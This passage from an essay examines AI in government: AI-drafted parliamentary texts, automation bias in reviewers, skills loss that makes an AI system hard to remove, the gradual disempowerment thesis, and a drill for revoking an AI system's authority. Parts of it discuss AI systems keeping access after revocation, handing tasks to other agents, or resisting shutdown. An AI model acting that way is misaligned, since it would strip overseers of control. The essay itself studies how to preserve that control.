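| Swedish motions, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earlier texts predate ChatGPT, so their figures measure the program's mistakes. Subtracting those figures leaves roughly 13% of the recent British statements and 8% of the Swedish motions with at least one AI-written passage. Suvanto and colleagues searched all the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

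Press coverage mislabelled the British texts they had tested, which were written statements that ministers make to Parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) calls them motions, and Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) calls them speeches. Because ministers make these statements, the British figures reflect government departments more than ordinary members. A separate analysis by The Economist found that AI had helped to draft about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian reprint.

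Chatbot-like wording in a minister's text is only weak evidence that a chatbot influenced her decisions, since she may know what she wants and use it to polish the prose. People can also admire an AI adviser without doing what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ.

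Influence on a politician's thinking would leave even less trace than influence on wording. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry about this for *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, and the ministry replied that he does not use them in his capacity as minister. No record of his official work would therefore show what the chatbots contributed.

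### When a signature becomes a formality

Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human approval of AI output is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, most people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift blame to the person who signed off.

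Someone who reviews an AI system's recommendations can stop checking them without deciding to. Suppose she checks the first hundred carefully and finds them sound. Checking the next one would take ten minutes, agreeing without checking would take five seconds, and she has to write a memo only if she disagrees. If the system errs once in 500 cases, she also gets hardly any practice at recognising errors.

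Recent experiments show how strongly people can be drawn to rely on AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one helped only a little. Answering film trivia is very different from deciding whether to order a demolition, and an official who regularly caught the system's mistakes would presumably become warier.

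Professionals also deferred to AI in an experiment for the European Commission. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The staff were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so carelessness may not fully explain the result.

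Other research is more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions*, ran three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no greater tendency to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert. That comparison would miss officials who accepted both without thinking, and the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers caught most of the system's mistakes in a test of AI help with these judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges and reports results ranging from 70% adherence to frequent overrides. Overrides do not prove good judgement, because some of them varied with the defendant's race.

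Scrutiny may also fade over months, which a short experiment cannot detect. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that when people reviewed code written by AI agents, approvals rose over time while reviewers' comments fell by 28%. Trust that the agents had earned could explain some of this, but the paper argues that the drop in comments is too large for that to explain all of it. Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell agents, have both told the US government that users who see too many confirmation prompts start approving them without looking, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

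Managers can make an official's approval a better check on the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and train on cases where the system is known to be wrong. An auditor could also add 20 wrong recommendations to an ordinary month's work without telling the official. If she stopped 6 of them, the city would know that she catches roughly 30% of such errors. These measures take time, and judging every case independently would use up most of the time that the software saves.

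Parliaments disagree about where to spend that time. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) describes a speaker at an American conference for legislators who wants the amount of review to depend on the stakes. It also describes a POPVOX Foundation framework that would permanently reserve voting, signing and authenticating the official record for people. Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to declare how far AI was involved, and a fully automated document cannot serve as an official source. The Chilean rule depends on honest declarations, and Suvanto and colleagues found no such declarations when they looked in London and Stockholm. The POPVOX rule is easier to enforce, but it protects little if members sign whatever the software has drafted.

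### How dependence grows

An office can come to depend on an AI system through a series of sensible decisions. Imagine that ten permit officials decide 40 applications each a week, and the city brings in an AI system to clear a backlog. It works, so builders plan around two-day permits and submit more applications. When officials retire, the city saves money by not replacing them. The remaining staff mostly approve the system's verdicts and get slower at working without it.

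| Time | Applications a week | Officials | Decisions they could make without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 400 | 10 | 400 |
| Year 3 | 500 | 6 | 240 |
| Year 6 | 600 | 3 | 90 |

In year 6 the council still has every legal power it had at the start. Before voting to use those powers, councillors would know that the office would then fall behind by 510 applications a week, with more than 2,000 builders and homeowners waiting after a month.

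New staff would not solve the problem quickly, because the routine cases that once taught beginners the work now go to the system. The IPU reports the same worry among parliamentary officials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that overseers may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge a system's output, possibly long before anything visibly fails. The office will also have fitted its forms, archives and staff training to one supplier's product, so even switching to another AI company would be hard.

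Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, elections could continue while governments had less reason to care about the result. Companies and culture would also become less responsive to people, and changes in each area would reinforce changes in the others. For example, a government that drew its revenue from AI firms would tend to write laws that suited them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone choosing the outcome.

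Critics reply that capable and loyal AI systems could warn people about a gradual loss of control and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues stress that competition can defeat even people who see the danger. A country that kept its human officials might lose investment to one that replaced them. Critics can also point to pensioners, who do little paid work and do not serve in armies, yet have a great deal of influence because they vote. Pensioners are a good counterexample to any claim that political power requires economic usefulness. But they live in states where human officials count the votes and would mostly refuse an order to ignore them, and the paper is about what happens when software has replaced those officials.

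The theory is hard to test because it concerns decades and whole civilisations. The permit office is a much smaller case. A council that saw its staff numbers falling could reverse this by hiring, but only while it still had people who could train the recruits.

### Who else could switch it off

People other than voters might also remove an AI system from office. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide, according to Boston Global Forum's *When a Nation Restricts a Model*. Munro, a blogger responding to a white paper on the subject, names the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in *Whose Trust Is It Anyway?* and describes how users in New Zealand lost them overnight. Neither account is first-hand.

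If a member of New Zealand's AI panel had run on one of those models, a decision in Washington would have removed it from the panel. New Zealand's ministers and voters would have had no say in that decision, and nobody in Wellington could have reversed it. At the IPU meeting in May, before the American order, one parliament had already reported that a commercial model it used had become unavailable with little notice. Munro points out that such dependence is older than today's AI, since RealMe, the login for 163 New Zealand government services, runs on Microsoft's cloud.

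A developer might also change how a system votes without removing it from its seat. An American court has treated that kind of influence as a danger in a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Earlier, in August, a court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional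 retaliation for the company's speech.

The ruling concerns military supply and settles nothing about public office, but a legislature could hardly ignore its reasoning. If a defence ministry may reject a model because its maker can alter it, a parliament has at least as much reason to worry about an AI member that its maker can alter between votes.

If a government ran a fixed copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, the developer could not withdraw or change that copy. The government would need engineers to maintain it and would have to find and fix dangerous flaws itself. Those engineers could also tamper with it, so control would pass from the developer to the government but not necessarily to voters.

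### What developers promise about oversight

Developers have published rules that bear on whether their models would accept removal. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not undermine legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may openly refuse a task, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape monitoring to resist correction. The document says that giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power is a much larger step than letting them do more work on their own, and that such decisions warrant extreme caution and should be avoided now wherever possible. Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, which partly answers Nguyen's fear of machines that obey too well.

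OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, and makes models' service to people subject to human oversight within boundaries that OpenAI sets. In a 2025 edition, OpenAI told models not to adopt goals of their own such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown.

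On this point the developers are closer to the opponents of AI seats than to the supporters. They also have a commercial interest, because customers are more likely to buy a system that they expect to obey them. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and only testing can show whether the models behave that way. A public body would also be concerned that the overseer described in these texts is mainly the developer. A model could accept every correction from its maker while the town council using it had no one to ask for a correction.

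### Expiry dates, spare staff and second suppliers

If an AI member's mandate has an expiry date, its supporters have to assemble a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents having to assemble one to remove it. Such clauses have a mixed record. The US Congress put expiry dates on many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended others before they lapsed in 2020. The council in the example would face even more pressure to renew, because letting the system's mandate lapse in year 6 would mean telling 2,000 people to wait.

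Regular reauthorisation works better if the legislature has to see evidence first. A statute could require a report on how often officials had overruled the system, how many of them could still do the job without it, and what happened the last time the office tried to work without it. Without this report, the legislature could not renew the seat. Members could still ignore a bad report, but they would have to do so publicly.

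Keeping people in practice is the most direct safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that managers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. If the permit office set aside one application in ten for this, officials would decide 60 a week by themselves. That would preserve their skill, but there would still be too few of them to handle all 600 after a recall. The city would also need a plan for the shortage, such as borrowing inspectors from neighbouring towns and deciding urgent repairs before new decks.

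A second supplier protects against the loss of the first. If two suppliers each had a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 400. But the risks may not be independent, since one export order could cover both suppliers. The backup might also share the first model's blind spots, as the agents on Habermolt's deliberation site seemed to. The IPU advises mapping which models and data each service depends on, planning for disruption and keeping work portable. This advice is sound, but it mainly helps an office replace one AI system with another, and residents who wanted a human to decide would still need the officials.

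### A test of recall

A city would have to try running without its AI system to find out whether it could manage, because nobody can tell that from a statute or an emergency switch. Hospitals do something similar when they practise treating patients with paper records in case the computers fail.

In a serious test of whether a city could take power back from an AI system, whoever has the legal power to revoke the system's role would do so without warning the department or the supplier. An auditor would record how long the system kept acting after the order. The auditor should also look for access that survived the order, such as a password that still worked or a task the system had handed to another agent. If the city had to ask the supplier to turn the system off, the test would show that the city depends on the supplier to carry out its order.

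Staff would then do the work alone for a month, using only records they could open without the supplier's help. A one-day drill would be too easy, because a day's applications can wait until the next morning. The city would also have to stop officials from consulting a chatbot on their own phones, or the test would not show whether they could work without AI. To protect the public, auditors could run a copy of the system whose verdicts only they could see, and step in if an official was about to approve a dangerous staircase.

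The council should set the pass mark beforehand. It might require staff to meet the legal deadline for urgent applications, make no more serious errors than they did before the system was introduced, and keep the backlog small enough to clear within three months. In the example, the office would pass in year 1 and fail badly in year 6. If the office failed, the council would have to either hire officials or admit that it had little practical power to revoke the system's authority. Those who support AI seats on the condition that people can take them back should then want the system to lose its vote until the office passed.

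The test would be harder to score in a legislature, which has no error rate to check. Members could spend a month drafting and amending a bill with only human staff, then answer detailed questions about its clauses from opponents and journalists. Comparing these answers with their answers about an AI-assisted bill would show whether they understood the AI-assisted bill less well.

Even a demanding drill leaves out the politics of a real recall. The supplier would lobby to keep its contract, and residents who got their permits in two days would complain about waiting six weeks. Some councillors would probably have campaigned on the system's success. Councils should therefore sometimes run the drill when the system is popular and removing it would be inconvenient. If they practise only in quiet months, they will not find out whether they can withstand that pressure.
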